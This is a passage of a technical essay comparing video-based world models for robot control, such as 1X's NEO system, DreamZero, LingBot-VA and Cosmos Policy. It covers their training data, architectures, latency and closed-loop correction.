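The 70 hours of robot data cover only the video model. NEO also needs the inverse dynamics model to move, and that model was trained on 400 hours. 1X doesn't specify whether the 400 hours include any of the 70, so the total is between 400 and 470 hours.

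1X's 470 hours is a lot by the standards of public datasets. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists 350 hours for DROID, 305.5 for RoboMIND and 2,976 for AgiBot World. 1X used more hours than DROID contains, and NVIDIA calls DROID a large dataset. DreamZero, which predicts video and movements together, used a similar amount (500 hours), so 1X's separate inverse dynamics model doesn't appear to have saved much robot data.

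A dataset of 470 hours is very small by the standards of the biggest current policies. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* pretrained a VLA on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. 1X's own comparison was with VLAs that need tens of thousands of hours of robot data, and 470 hours is only about a twentieth of 10,000.

1X's hours are also a different kind of data, since most are unfiltered recordings used to train the inverse dynamics model. Even at full teleoperation prices, 470 hours would cost between about $55,000 and $136,000. More importantly, 1X doesn't have to pay for more data for each new task, as long as the video model can generate a good clip of it.

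I think the statement is fair if "large-scale" means thousands of hours. The word "pre-training" narrows it further, since 1X used its robot data at later stages. Still, NEO learned from more than web video and a little robot data. 1X has shown that a few hundred hours of data from one robot, almost none of which show the task in question, can be enough for some success on new tasks.

1X might manage with less data. Ye and colleagues moved DreamZero from one robot to another with 30 minutes of play data, although the model had already learned from hundreds of hours on the first robot. 1X hasn't reported how NEO performs when the inverse dynamics model trains on, say, 40 hours instead of 400.

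### The World Model Lab

In June 2026, 1X opened a World Model Lab to pretrain its own video model. Five months earlier, it had presented fine-tuning someone else's model as a working recipe. A company may want its own model for reasons of cost, licensing or independence, so the new lab doesn't necessarily mean that 1X thought fine-tuning had reached its limits.

There are also technical reasons for a company to do its own pretraining. It can include depth data or a second camera from the start, which might reduce NEO's missed grasps. It can also design the network to run faster than the current 11 seconds per clip and choose how much of the pretraining video shows hands at work.

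Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on what fine-tuning alone achieves. They trained two models in the same way on the same simulated two-armed tasks. One started from plain Wan 2.2 and succeeded in 80.6 percent of trials. The other started from LingBot-VA, which is Wan 2.2 after further training on the 16,000 hours of robot data, and succeeded in 92.0 percent. On three-step tasks the gap was twice as wide, with success rates of 67.6 and 90.4 percent.

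An existing video model was thus a good starting point, and a long additional stage of training made it considerably better, especially at longer tasks. But that stage trained LingBot-VA on movements as well as video, and both the test and some of the stage's data were simulated. Li and colleagues also never trained a video model from scratch, so their result supports adding a lot of robot data to an existing model at least as much as it supports building a new one.

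Rhoda AI, another robotics company, built its own base model. According to *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, a RoboPapers podcast episode with members of Rhoda AI's team, the model was trained on hundreds of years of video. One hundred years is about 876,000 hours, nearly a thousand times as much video as 1X used in its egocentric stage. Rhoda AI still needs robot data to adapt the model to a new task, about 20 hours in the best cases.

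## Other ways to get robot actions from a video model

1X trains one network to generate a clip and a second to extract the movements. Other groups give both jobs to one network, stop generating the video partway, or skip it once training is over. Ye and colleagues describe DreamZero with a version of the chain rule that also fits most of these alternatives:

$$p(V, A \mid o_{\le t}, q_t, l) = p(V \mid o_{\le t}, q_t, l)\; p(A \mid o_{\le t}, V, q_t)$$

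As before, $V$ stands for the future images, $A$ for the movements and $l$ for the instruction. The model also receives $o_{\le t}$, all camera images up to the present, and $q_t$, the robot's joint positions. On the right, $p(V \mid \dots)$ is the video factor and $p(A \mid \dots)$ is the movement factor. The movement factor is an inverse dynamics model and, like 1X's, doesn't receive the instruction.

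The equation holds whether a developer trains one network or two, so it can't show which is better. 1X trains a separate network for each of the two factors, while DreamZero trains one network to learn the left-hand side directly.

A robot needs only the movements, and their probability is a sum over every video that might go with them:

$$p(A \mid o_{\le t}, q_t, l) = \int p(V \mid o_{\le t}, q_t, l)\; p(A \mid o_{\le t}, V, q_t)\, dV$$

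Nobody can compute this sum over all possible videos. 1X samples a single video and extracts the movements that match it. A VLA learns the left-hand side directly, without any video. Intermediate approaches are possible because $V$ can also be a half-finished video, a single future image or a compressed summary of the future.

### Video first, then movements

1X says in *From Video to Action* (2026), the technical post behind the January announcement, that its design follows DreamGen and an older system, UniPi. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi. Its video model continues one camera image according to a written instruction, and a small inverse dynamics network then infers one movement for each generated frame. In all the paper's experiments, the robot carried out the whole sequence in open loop.

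In text-to-video models of the time, the scene drifted during a clip, which made it impossible to infer movements reliably. Du and colleagues fixed the first frame to the real camera image and also supplied that image as input for every later frame. They had the model generate a few widely spaced frames first and then fill the gaps. On a simulated block-placing task, fixing the first frame raised success from 13.2 to 52.4 percent, and adding the other two changes raised it to 59.1 percent.

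UniPi trains its inverse dynamics network separately from the video model, and the paper notes that this network can be trained on a smaller, lower-quality dataset from a simulator. 1X's use of random play recordings follows the same logic.

UniPi controlled robots only in simulation. For real robot scenes, Du and colleagues evaluated the generated videos, using a classifier to predict from the last frame whether the task was complete. The classifier marked the task complete in 77.1 percent of clips from a model pretrained on internet data and 72.6 percent from one trained only on robot recordings. This evaluation did not show whether a physical robot could follow such a clip.

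UniPi could take a minute to generate a realistic video. Du and colleagues also warned that the model might hallucinate objects or movements when the camera sees only part of a scene. This risk matters more for a home robot than in their simulated tabletop tasks. If someone asks NEO for a cup from a closed cupboard, the video model has to generate the inside of the cupboard without an image of it.

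NVIDIA describes much of the recent work as an improved version of UniPi, and says it came several years later mainly because the necessary tools were missing. UniPi's video model had to be trained from scratch, which NVIDIA estimates took roughly $1.67 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, far more than most robotics labs had the computing resources to run. Later groups could start from open models such as Wan.

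LingBot-VA, from Robbyant, also predicts video before movements, but it does so for one short chunk at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, write the result as a product over chunks:

$$p(V, A \mid o_t) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(V_n \mid o_t, V_{<n}, A_{<n})\; p(A_n \mid o_t, V_{\le n}, A_{<n})$$

Here $V_n$ is the $n$th chunk of compressed video, $A_n$ is the group of movements that leads to it, and the formula omits the instruction for brevity. Past movements appear in both factors, so the next chunk of video depends on what the robot has done. In 1X's system, the video model receives nothing from the inverse dynamics model.

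Li and colleagues built LingBot-VA from two linked networks. The video network starts as the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, and a much narrower movement network brings the total to 5.3 billion. Each network has its own weights, but they exchange information through shared attention at every layer, in what is called a Mixture-of-Transformers. After the robot carries out a chunk, the program replaces the predicted images in the model's memory with the real camera images, so if the tissue slipped, the next prediction starts from an image that shows this.

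LingBot-VA also doesn't fully denoise its video. During training, Li and colleagues added noise to the video half the time, so the movement network learned to work from blurry input. In simulation, cutting the video denoising from 25 steps to 15 changed the success rate from 92.93 to 92.91 percent, which suggests the last steps mostly add detail that isn't needed to control the arm.

Keeping the history gives LingBot-VA a kind of memory. One of Li and colleagues' test tasks was to wipe a plate exactly six times. A model that starts from one frame, as 1X's does, can't determine from that frame how many strokes the robot has already made. But Li and colleagues warn that, by relying on history, LingBot-VA can overfit to the order of events in its training data and may fail when a person undoes part of the task, for example by taking an object back out of a box.

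Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, in *mimic-video*, use even less of the video. They tune Cosmos-Predict2, an open NVIDIA video model with 2 billion parameters, on recordings of robots and then freeze it. A separate decoder learns to output movements from the numbers inside one of the frozen model's layers:

$$h = v^{(k)}(z_{\text{past}},\, z^{\tau}_{\text{future}},\, l,\, \tau), \qquad A \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid q_t, h, \tau)$$

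Here $z$ is compressed video, $h$ is the output of layer $k$, and $\tau$ is the noise left in the future part of the video, from 1 for pure noise to 0 for finished frames. At $\tau = 1$, the program runs the video model once, without producing a picture. The layer's output still contains useful information, because the network has to form some estimate of what comes next to predict which noise to remove.

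To find out what limits the robot's performance, Pai and colleagues gave the decoder features from recordings of the task done correctly, instead of the video model's own predictions. The success rate became nearly perfect, even when they hadn't tuned the video model on robot data. This agrees with evidence from DreamGen and *RoboWM-Bench* that most failures start in the generated video.

Pai and colleagues then varied the noise level on four simulated tasks. The best single setting was pure noise, which is also the fastest. Choosing a level for each task improved results on three of the four, so partial denoising sometimes helped, but fully denoising the video didn't. The researchers suggest that generated video contains artifacts unlike anything in the decoder's training data.

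Generation artifacts can't be the only cause. When the decoder was given real future video, which has no such artifacts, with varying amounts of noise, its error was lowest at about $\tau = 0.4$ and rose sharply as the video became clean. The training procedure rarely sampled noise levels close to zero, so the error may have risen because the decoder was trained on little clean video. 1X trains its inverse dynamics model on clean recordings, so the result doesn't show that finished frames are bad for NEO.

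mimic-video's own weak point is its single, fixed camera view, which Pai and colleagues name as a limit on spatial reasoning and on handling hidden objects. At the default setting there is also no clip for a person to check. If the model misunderstands "pull tissue" as an instruction to lift the box, nobody will know until the arm moves.

### Predicting video and movements together

Ye and colleagues turned Wan into DreamZero by adding small encoders for joint positions and movements, and a decoder that converts the network's output back into motor commands. The rest of the network is still the video model. DreamZero takes in the instruction, the joint positions and the camera images so far, with views from several cameras joined into one picture. It outputs a chunk of video and the matching movements.

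Both start as noise, and the network denoises them in the same pass. With $z_s$ and $a_s$ for the partly noisy video and movements, a single network estimates both directions at once:

$$(\hat u_z,\, \hat u_a) = u_\theta(z_s,\, a_s,\, s \mid o_{\le t}, q_t, l)$$

Using the same noise level $s$ for the video and the actions made training converge faster at the start. It also means the model generates the actions together with the video, whereas 1X's inverse dynamics model starts only after the clip is complete.

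Ye and colleagues chose a single network because they believed it would align video and movement better. If the motor command closes the robot's fingers a quarter of a second before they close around a cup in the video, the hand closes too early and misses the cup. The researchers also kept the video at its original frame rate, since dropping frames would make it harder to match each picture with its command.

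After each chunk, DreamZero replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real ones, as LingBot-VA does. LingBot-VA also feeds past movements back as input, but DreamZero feeds back only images, because Ye and colleagues worried that errors in earlier movements would spread to later ones.

NVIDIA points out that joint prediction has its own risk, because the same weights must handle a lot of visual data and much less movement data. Joint prediction also doesn't protect the robot from a bad plan. Ye and colleagues found that DreamZero's movements closely followed its generated video, and that better video led directly to better movement. If the video showed the robot lifting the whole tissue box, the movements would presumably lift it too.

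*Cosmos Policy* (2026) presents a joint model from NVIDIA and Stanford that needs no new network parts. A video model already denoises a sequence of compressed frames, so the researchers encoded the other data as frames too. For a robot with three cameras, the sequence has eleven frames: one blank, one for joint positions, three camera images, one for the movements, one for the future joint positions, three future images and one for a score of the future state.

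One method makes a movement look like a frame by scaling its numbers to between −1 and 1 and copying them until they fill the frame. After denoising, the program averages the copies. If four copies of the value 0.30 came out as 0.28, 0.33, 0.29 and 0.30, their average would still be 0.30.

The movements come before the future images in this sequence. That corresponds to the chain rule taken in the opposite order:

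$$p(V, A \mid o_t, l) = p(A \mid o_t, l)\; p(V \mid o_t, A, l)$$

Here the policy proposes movements first, and the video factor predicts their results, as a simulator would. In its simplest mode, Cosmos Policy generates all its outputs in parallel and uses only the movements. In its planning mode, it proposes several sets of movements, predicts the outcome of each and carries out the set with the highest predicted score.

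Cosmos Policy's planning mode resembles 1X's tissue study, in which choosing the best of eight clips raised success from 30 to 45 percent. 1X chose among clips of what should happen, whereas Cosmos Policy ranks predictions of what particular movements would cause. These predictions can show a failure, which text-steered clips rarely do. 1X acknowledges that NEO's clips are overly optimistic.

The researchers found that training on demonstrations alone wasn't enough for planning, because nearly all of them succeeded and predicting failure well requires examples of failure. They had to run the policy, record its successes and failures, and train the model further on those recordings. Cosmos Policy also predicts only one future moment, the end of the current chunk, and doesn't use past images, so it would have the same trouble counting plate wipes as a model that starts from a single frame.

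Praxis-1 is a larger joint model. Runway describes it as a diffusion transformer that predicts video and movements together. It is a mixture of experts, so only some parts of the network run on any given input, and it needs less computation than its size suggests. Runway lists the inputs as camera images, the robot's state and a task. The output is the robot's next movements.

Runway released Praxis-1's weights on 11 November 2026, along with code for tuning either all the weights or only a small added set. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore examine the model's failures, which isn't possible with the 1X World Model. Praxis-1 did better than the other world action models on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark, but it still failed in more than half of 1,200 simulated episodes.

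### Leaving out the video at run time

Predicting video might help mainly during training, by forcing a network to learn how objects move. If so, a robot could skip generating video while it operates. Fast-WAM tests this idea. According to NVIDIA, it uses Wan and two linked networks, like LingBot-VA, and it learned to predict both video and movements during training. At run time it outputs only movements, several times faster than models that generate video.

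Fast-WAM nearly matched LingBot-VA on simulated benchmarks without large-scale robot pretraining. That result is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Li and colleagues. When they removed video generation from LingBot-VA and kept video only as an extra training signal, success on the simulated two-armed tasks fell from 92.93 to 48.31 percent.

One possible explanation is that Li and colleagues designed the rest of LingBot-VA around a predicted video, so removing the video disabled the system in a way that wouldn't affect a model designed to work without one. The mimic-video results also support Fast-WAM's position, since mimic-video's decoder worked well from a single pass over noise. NVIDIA's reviewer remains unconvinced that simulation results settle the question.

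For 1X, the more important problem is the choice of tasks. LingBot-VA's simulated benchmarks include demonstrations of every task, so a network can learn directly which movements go with which instruction. NEO had no robot demonstrations of ironing, so the clip may be the only thing that connects the word "iron" to a sideways motion of the hand. A test on familiar tasks therefore gives little evidence of how NEO would perform without the clip.

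Being-H0.7 replaces the video with a compressed plan. NVIDIA's account describes two branches during training. One sees the images that came after the present moment, passes them through a frozen visual encoder and compresses them into a small set of vectors. The other sees only the present and learns to produce the same vectors. Writing $h$ for the plan, the system approximates

$$p(A \mid o_t, l) = \int p(h \mid o_t, l)\; p(A \mid o_t, h, l)\, dh$$

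At run time, the model drops the branch that needs future images, since those images don't exist yet. The remaining branch predicts $h$, and a flow-matching head turns $h$ into movements. Play-LMP, a 2019 system, used the same two-branch scheme on a small scale, with recordings of people steering a robot in free play. Being-H0.7 applies the scheme to a data mixture that includes 200,000 hours of egocentric video.

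Compressing the video is attractive because most of it is irrelevant to the task. A robot pulling a tissue needs to predict where the tissue will go and can ignore the pattern on the tablecloth. But compression may also drop details that matter, such as which edge of the tissue is sticking up, and a person can't find the omission by looking at a list of numbers. Using a vision-language model to reject bad plans would also require training a separate network to turn the plans back into pictures.

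### A goal image for a VLA

Pi-0.7, from Physical Intelligence, combines a generated picture with a VLA. As NVIDIA describes it, an image-generating model called BAGEL produces a picture of how the scene should look after the next part of the task. A VLA receives the picture and works out the movements. With $g$ for the goal image, the product becomes

$$p(g, A \mid o_t, l) = p(g \mid o_t, l)\; p(A \mid o_t, g, l)$$

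For the tissue task, $g$ might show the hand above the box with the tissue already pulled out. The VLA then doesn't have to infer the goal from the words "pull tissue". NVIDIA reports that training with goal images converges faster and makes movement prediction more direct.

However, a single picture of a goal several seconds away doesn't specify how to reach it. The hand could take many paths, and some of them would knock over the box. The VLA has to fill in the path using its robot training. This design therefore relies more on the movement factor, which brings back some of the need for robot demonstrations that 1X wanted to avoid.

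Pi-0.7's image generator only has to depict one moment correctly. A 1X clip, by contrast, has to show a possible grasp in every frame, and a cup that jumps two centimetres halfway through can spoil the attempt. Pi-0.7's goal image can still show the wrong result, such as the whole box in the robot's hand, and the VLA would then steer the robot toward that result.

### Where 1X stands

| System | How developers train the video and movement parts | What the system generates before the robot moves |
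|---|---|---|
| UniPi | Separately | A finished clip, then movements |
| 1X World Model | Separately | A finished five-second clip, then movements |
| mimic-video | Separately, with a decoder that reads a frozen video model | By default, movements only |
| LingBot-VA | Together, in two linked networks | A partly denoised chunk of video, then movements |
| DreamZero | Together, in one network | A chunk of video and movements at the same time |
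| Cosmos Policy | Together, in one network | Movements, one future moment and a score |
| Praxis-1 | Together, in one network | Video and movements |
| Fast-WAM | Together, in two linked networks | Movements only |
| Being-H0.7 | Together, with a compressed plan in place of video | A plan, then movements |
| Pi-0.7 | Separately | A goal image, then movements |

The 1X World Model is closest to UniPi. It uses a separate inverse dynamics model to infer the robot's actions once the video frames are fully generated, and information passes only from the video to the actions.

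Because ordinary video connects the two parts, 1X could replace the unnamed video model with one from its World Model Lab and keep the inverse dynamics model, provided the new clips show NEO in the same way. With mimic-video, Pai and colleagues would need a new decoder for a new video model, because their decoder takes its input from one particular layer of one particular network.

The inverse dynamics model also needs no demonstrations of the task, so the same model works for ironing a shirt and opening a door. Joint models share part of this advantage. DreamZero, for example, also learned from video without motor commands. But a joint model normally learns movement inside the large video network, so adding movement data means retraining that network, while 1X can retrain the small inverse dynamics model alone.

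Finished frames allow people to inspect the plan, too, which Du and colleagues listed among UniPi's advantages.

The main objection is that errors in the video carry over uncorrected into the robot's actions. The inverse dynamics model extracts the movements from a clip whether or not the clip makes sense, and 1X's filter can reject a clip but not repair it.

The separation also affects training. In the earlier depth example, a two-centimetre error changed the hand's width by only four pixels, which training on video alone barely penalizes. In a jointly trained model, the same error also puts the movement off by two centimetres, and training penalizes that directly. This should push the network to represent depth more accurately, although none of these groups has measured the effect in isolation. 1X partly compensates by choosing the checkpoint whose clips yield the most accurate movements,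 but none of the checkpoints it chooses from was trained on movement errors.

Generating finished frames also takes time. LingBot-VA can stop denoising early because its movement network was trained to use noisy video. 1X's inverse dynamics model relies on Depth Anything, which other researchers built for ordinary photographs, so it would probably need a new visual backbone and new training to do the same.

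The one-way design doesn't cause everything that goes wrong once NEO starts moving. DreamZero's tight coupling keeps its video and movements consistent, but DreamZero corrects a mistaken plan only by taking in real images after each chunk. A system with separate networks can do that too. Du and colleagues described a version of UniPi that generates a new video after every movement, and they used open-loop control only to save computation. 1X could keep both of its networks and replan more often if they ran fast enough.

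We don't know whether joint training would make NEO more reliable, because no one has compared the designs on equal terms with NEO's data. Systems across the field are hard to compare because they differ in their video model, training signal and run-time procedure all at once. *OpenWAM*, a framework from Stanford, addresses this by starting from one copy of Wan 2.2 trained further on robot video. Researchers can switch between predicting video and movements jointly and predicting video first, then movements, while the rest of the architecture stays the same.

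### Are ordinary video models the wrong starting point?

All the designs that build on Wan or Cosmos rest on the assumption that a network made to generate convincing video is a good base for controlling a robot. Zhang and colleagues, who developed LingBot-VA 2.0 at Robbyant, reject it. They consider models made for digital content inherently inadequate for the physical world, and they criticize their own first version as well as DreamZero on these grounds.

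Zhang and colleagues object mainly to the network that compresses video before denoising. It is trained to reproduce pixels, so it may devote as much capacity to the grain of a wooden table as to the gap between a finger and a cup. They also object to training on whole clips at once, because early frames can then draw on later ones, which a robot never has. LingBot-VA fixed this by retraining Wan to use only earlier frames, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that retraining on scarce robot data erases some of what the model learned from the web.

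LingBot-VA 2.0 therefore uses a new compression network and a video model trained from scratch to predict forwards. The compression network still learns to reconstruct pixels, but training also pulls its output towards the features of a frozen network that recognizes what is in an image. A further part learns something like movements from video that has no motor commands. For two consecutive compressed frames $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, it computes

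$$\ell_t = q_\phi(z_t, z_{t+1}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = K_t z_t + \delta_t$$

The vector $\ell_t$, called a latent action, is much smaller than a frame. Another network uses it to compute $K_t$, which moves the contents of the frame around, and $\delta_t$, which adds any changes that moving them can't produce. Training reduces the difference between the predicted frame $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the real next frame. Since $\ell_t$ is too small to hold a copy of that frame, it has to encode the change, for example that a hand moved left and took a cup with it.

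Latent actions from web video provide an approximate substitute for motor commands. 1X's video model has no such substitute in its egocentric footage, from which it learns only to predict the next frames. But latent actions also capture changes that no robot caused, such as a curtain moving in the wind, and developers still need robot recordings to connect them to real joints.

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that neighbouring chunks of video often look almost the same, so a network can score well by copying the last frame. They made LingBot-VA 2.0 predict several future chunks at once. Copying then works poorly, because the hand moves visibly over a few chunks.

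The criticism fits one of NEO's failures well. A clip in which the hand stops two centimetres short of the tissue looks almost perfect, so training a model for appearance does little to prevent it. But "inherently inadequate" is too strong, because NEO carried out some new tasks with an adapted video model, and the first LingBot-VA did well with Wan. LingBot-VA 2.0 changed the compression, the training, the network and the run-time procedure all at once, so its better results can't show that the focus on appearance was the main problem.

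Odyssey, an AI lab in Palo Alto, has instead built a general model of the visual world to serve as a base for many machines. Popa (2026) reported in *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* (The Next Web, 8 October) that the company showed Odyssey-3 controlling robot arms, driving a car on roads in India and guiding drones indoors. The humanoid company Flexion has built policies on Odyssey-3. Popa doesn't describe how Odyssey gets movements from the model, so it isn't clear which of the designs above its design resembles.

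Odyssey trained the arms on tens of hours of robot demonstrations, and says the arms recovered from mistakes that weren't in the demonstrations, such as a missed grasp. To recover, a robot has to look again after the miss and choose a new movement, whereas NEO's system would carry on with the rest of its clip and lift an empty hand. The driving policy also needed its own data, about 20 hours, so "one base" means a shared starting point rather than a single program that runs everything unchanged.

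### A demonstration in place of a written prompt

S1, a model from the robotics company Skild AI, takes a demonstration video as its prompt. LingBot-VA 2.0 accepts human demonstration videos too, which it compresses in the same way as its camera images. In the notation used above, the model conditions on a demonstration $d$ as well as, or in place of, the words:

$$p(V, A \mid o_t, d, l)$$

The demonstration supplies much of the detail that 1X's video model has to generate on its own. For "pull tissue", a video of someone pinching the paper and pulling it up rules out lifting the box. A demonstration can also show details that are hard to describe, such as how far to tilt a watering can or how a particular family folds its towels.

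The person in the video has different hands from the robot's, and may be standing on the other side of the table or using a different box. If the robot copied the path of the person's hand exactly, it would miss the tissue, so the model must work out which parts of the demonstration are essential and apply them to the scene in front of the robot's camera.

This approach also requires more work from the user. Someone has to film the task or find a suitable video, whereas a NEO owner only has to type two words. Making one recording is little work for a chore that the household repeats every day. But most people wouldn't film a demonstration for a request such as "bring me the blue cup", because getting the cup themselves would be easier.

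## Speed, and correcting a movement while it happens

When a person asks NEO for the blue cup, the robot's hand takes about 12 seconds to start moving, and nearly all of that time goes into generating video. Each denoising step needs the result of the previous one, so extra GPUs can shorten a step but can't run all the steps at once. Each step also processes the whole clip through a large network. NVIDIA says that a world action model often processes a sequence around ten times as long as a VLA's, because a VLA takes in only one or a few images and some text.

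Someone making a film can wait for a clip. A robot has to act in a room that may change while it waits.

### Twelve seconds of computing for five of movement

A 20-second chore would take four of 1X's five-second clips. If NEO took a new picture before each clip, then waited 11 seconds for several GPUs to generate the video and one more for the movements, the chore would last

$$4 \times (11 + 1 + 5) = 68 \text{ seconds},$$

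and NEO would stand still for 48 of them. This is a calculation, not a measurement, since 1X treats tasks longer than five seconds as future work.

Generating the next clip while NEO carries out the current one would cut the total to 53 seconds. But the next clip would then have to start from the predicted last frame of the current clip, because NEO wouldn't have reached that point yet. NEO would still pause for seven seconds between clips. To remove the pauses, 1X would have to generate each clip and extract its movements in under five seconds, 2.4 times faster than in January.

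Some video generators are already that fast. vLLM (2026), a post from a software project for running large models, reports generating a 10-second video with sound in about 8.7 seconds on eight B300 GPUs. The speedup came mainly from cutting the number of passes through the network from 49 to four. The model and hardware differ from 1X's, so the result doesn't show how fast NEO's clips could be generated. Even with no pauses between clips, NEO would carry out each five-second clip without using new camera images to correct its movement.

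### When the object moves

Because NEO works in open loop, it can't react to changes once it has taken its picture. In closed-loop control, it would use new camera images to correct its plan as it moves.

If a child pushes the tissue box aside three seconds after NEO takes a picture, the system still spends the next nine seconds preparing a reach to the old position, and NEO's fingers close on nothing. If the box stays put but the tissue slips out of NEO's fingers two seconds into the motion, the empty hand still finishes the remaining three seconds of the clip. If the system then took a new picture and tried again, the second attempt would start 15 seconds after the slip.

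Objects that keep moving are harder still. A cup on a conveyor belt travelling at 10 centimetres per second moves 1.2 metres during a 12-second wait and 1.5 centimetres during a 150-millisecond wait. A video model might predict the belt's steady motion, but not a nudge to the cup.

Touching an object also makes the future less predictable. If fingers close on a paper cup a few millimetres off centre, the cup may tilt, turn or buckle, and the right next movement depends on which of these happens. A clip generated before the contact shows only one guess at the outcome. 1X says that reactive tasks and work with a lot of contact need faster inference. Pouring cereal is probably one of these tasks, because when to stop depends on how fast the cereal comes out. NEO never succeeded at it in 1X's trials, but 1X doesn't say whether the lack of feedback caused those failures.

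### How DreamZero got to 150 milliseconds

DreamZero, NVIDIA's joint model, initially took longer than 1X's system to compute each second of movement. Ye and colleagues report that it needed about 5.7 seconds on one GPU to compute a chunk of 48 movements, which the robot carries out in 1.6 seconds.

Their first change was to compute the next chunk while the robot moves. The motor controller follows the latest chunk while the model works from the latest camera images, so the robot has to wait only if the current chunk runs out before the model finishes. This doesn't make the model faster, and it wouldn't have been enough alone. The robot would have used up its chunk after 1.6 seconds and waited another 4.1. Ye and colleagues aimed to compute each chunk in less than about 200 milliseconds, so that it would arrive well before the old one ended.

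Ye and colleagues did this by making the computation itself 38 times faster. Part of the speedup came from splitting a standard technique called guidance across two GPUs. In guidance, the model runs twice at each denoising step, once with the instruction and once without, and the program uses the difference between the results to make the output follow the instruction more closely. Giving each run its own GPU cut the time per step by 47 percent.

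The largest saving came from reusing computation. DreamZero originally took 16 denoising steps, and at each one the network predicted the direction in which to push the noisy video and movements. That direction often changes little from one step to the next. The program measures the similarity of two successive directions $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$ as

$$\cos(v_{i-1}, v_i) = \frac{v_{i-1} \cdot v_i}{\|v_{i-1}\|\,\|v_i\|},$$

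which is 1 when they point the same way. Above a set threshold, it skips the network for the next few steps and reuses the last direction. On average, the network then runs four times instead of 16.

Ye and colleagues also compiled the network into a fixed series of GPU operations, so the GPU no longer waits for the main processor to issue each one. They switched to faster attention routines and moved the scheduler, which manages the denoising steps, onto the GPU. They stored most of the network's numbers in 4 bits each, and kept 8 or 16 bits for the parts most sensitive to rounding.

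The last change, DreamZero-Flash, required new training. Let $s$ run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean result. DreamZero normally trains with the same $s$ for video and movements. But if the model has only one denoising step, it must produce finished movements while the video is still mostly noise, a combination it never met in training. For Flash, Ye and colleagues chose the two levels separately:

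$$s_{\text{video}} = 1 - \eta, \quad \eta \sim \text{Beta}(7, 1), \qquad s_{\text{action}} \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 1)$$

This distribution lowers the average $s_{\text{video}}$ from 0.5 to 0.125, so the network learns to work out movements from very noisy video. It can then run once per chunk instead of four times.

The table shows how much each change contributed to the 38-fold speed-up. The gains multiply, so the share of a gain $g$ is $\ln g / \ln 38$. The times are calculated from the reported speed-ups.

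| Change | Speed-up so far | Gain from this change | Share of the total | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 GPU in place of an H100 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3% | 5.2 s |
| Guidance split over two GPUs | 1.8 | 1.6 | 14% | 3.2 s |
| Reused directions | 5.4 | 3.0 | 30% | 1.1 s |
| Compiled network | 10.9 | 2.0 | 19% | 0.52 s |
| Faster routines and scheduler | 14.8 | 1.4 | 8% | 0.39 s |
| Lower numerical precision | 16.6 | 1.1 | 3% | 0.34 s |
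| DreamZero-Flash | 38 | 2.3 | 23% | 0.15 s |

Ye and colleagues' test of Flash leaves it unclear whether the method reduces performance, though they say the whole speed-up comes without a loss. The robot had to clear a table of rubbish and dishes. With four denoising steps, it completed 83 percent of the task on average. With one step, it completed 52 percent using ordinary DreamZero and 74 percent using Flash. Both one-step results have standard errors of about ten points, so the nine-point drop from 83 to 74 could be chance, but the true loss could also be twice as large.

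The hardware is expensive too. The final version runs on two GB200 data-centre chips, and the 4-bit format requires that generation of GPU. On the older H100, the highest reported speed-up is 9.6 times, or about 0.6 seconds per chunk. The robot would still keep moving, since a chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, but it would detect a slip later. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that current VLAs can produce more than 20 chunks per second on consumer GPUs, while DreamZero produces about seven.

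They also say that a reactive policy has to respond within tens of milliseconds, and DreamZero takes 150. It can follow a cup that someone slides across the table, but it will often be too late to catch one that is tipping over.

### Putting real images back into the memory

Speed alone wouldn't keep DreamZero on course if it built each prediction on the one before. Suppose the model places a cup half a centimetre too far left in every chunk, relative to the images it started from. If each chunk starts from the predicted end of the last one, the error after $n$ chunks is

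$$e_n = e_{n-1} + 0.5 \text{ cm} = 0.5\,n \text{ cm}.$$

After eight chunks, or about 13 seconds, the model's predicted position for the cup would be off by four centimetres, and the hand would miss the cup. If each chunk starts from a real image, $e_{n-1}$ drops out and the error stays at half a centimetre.

This is why DreamZero replaces predicted frames with real ones. Its memory is a cache of intermediate results for past frames. After each chunk, it encodes the real camera images and stores those results in place of the predicted ones. The robot's cameras supply these images as it moves, whereas an ordinary video generator has no real footage to substitute for its predictions.

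The real images correct the model's estimate of where things are, but not a misunderstood instruction, and they can't show an object that the hand is hiding. The memory also covers only about six seconds, so DreamZero may have no record of where something was earlier in a chore.

Computing during movement creates another difficulty, because the scene has changed by the time a new chunk is ready. DreamZero keeps this gap short. LingBot-VA 2.0 tries to predict across it. While the robot carries out chunk $a_t$, the video network predicts the compressed image that will follow:

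$$\hat z_{t+1} = v_\theta(z_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

$z_{\le t}$ stands for the real images so far and $a_{\le t}$ for the movements, including those still under way. The model computes the next chunk from the predicted image $\hat z_{t+1}$. When the real image arrives, the program replaces the predicted image with it.

Zhang and colleagues warn that without this last step the robot is back in open loop. Video models tend to produce smooth continuations, so the model would keep extending its own predicted sequence even if something different had physically happened. Even with the correction, the robot reacts one chunk late. If the tissue slips during the third chunk, the model may already have computed the fourth on the assumption that the hand still holds it, so the robot reacts only in the fifth.

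### What other models need

Zhang and colleagues cut the computing time of LingBot-VA 2.0 from 927 to 142 milliseconds per chunk. They roughly halved it to 466 milliseconds by training the model to denoise in two steps instead of five for video and ten for movements. Compiling the network with 8-bit numbers then brought it down to 369 milliseconds, better handling of the stored history to 272, and removing repeated preparation work to 142.

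The resulting speed of LingBot-VA 2.0 is about seven chunks per second, roughly the same as DreamZero's. Zhang and colleagues report it as 225 hertz because they divide the 32 movements in a chunk by the time it takes to compute them, whereas Ye and colleagues count chunks and report 7 hertz for DreamZero. Counted in movements, DreamZero's speed would be 320 hertz. How often a model can take new images into account depends on how many chunks it produces per second.

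Zhang and colleagues demonstrated LingBot-VA 2.0 handling objects on a conveyor belt and playing air hockey. They don't report success rates for either task, but a system that waits 12 seconds between looking and moving couldn't attempt air hockey.

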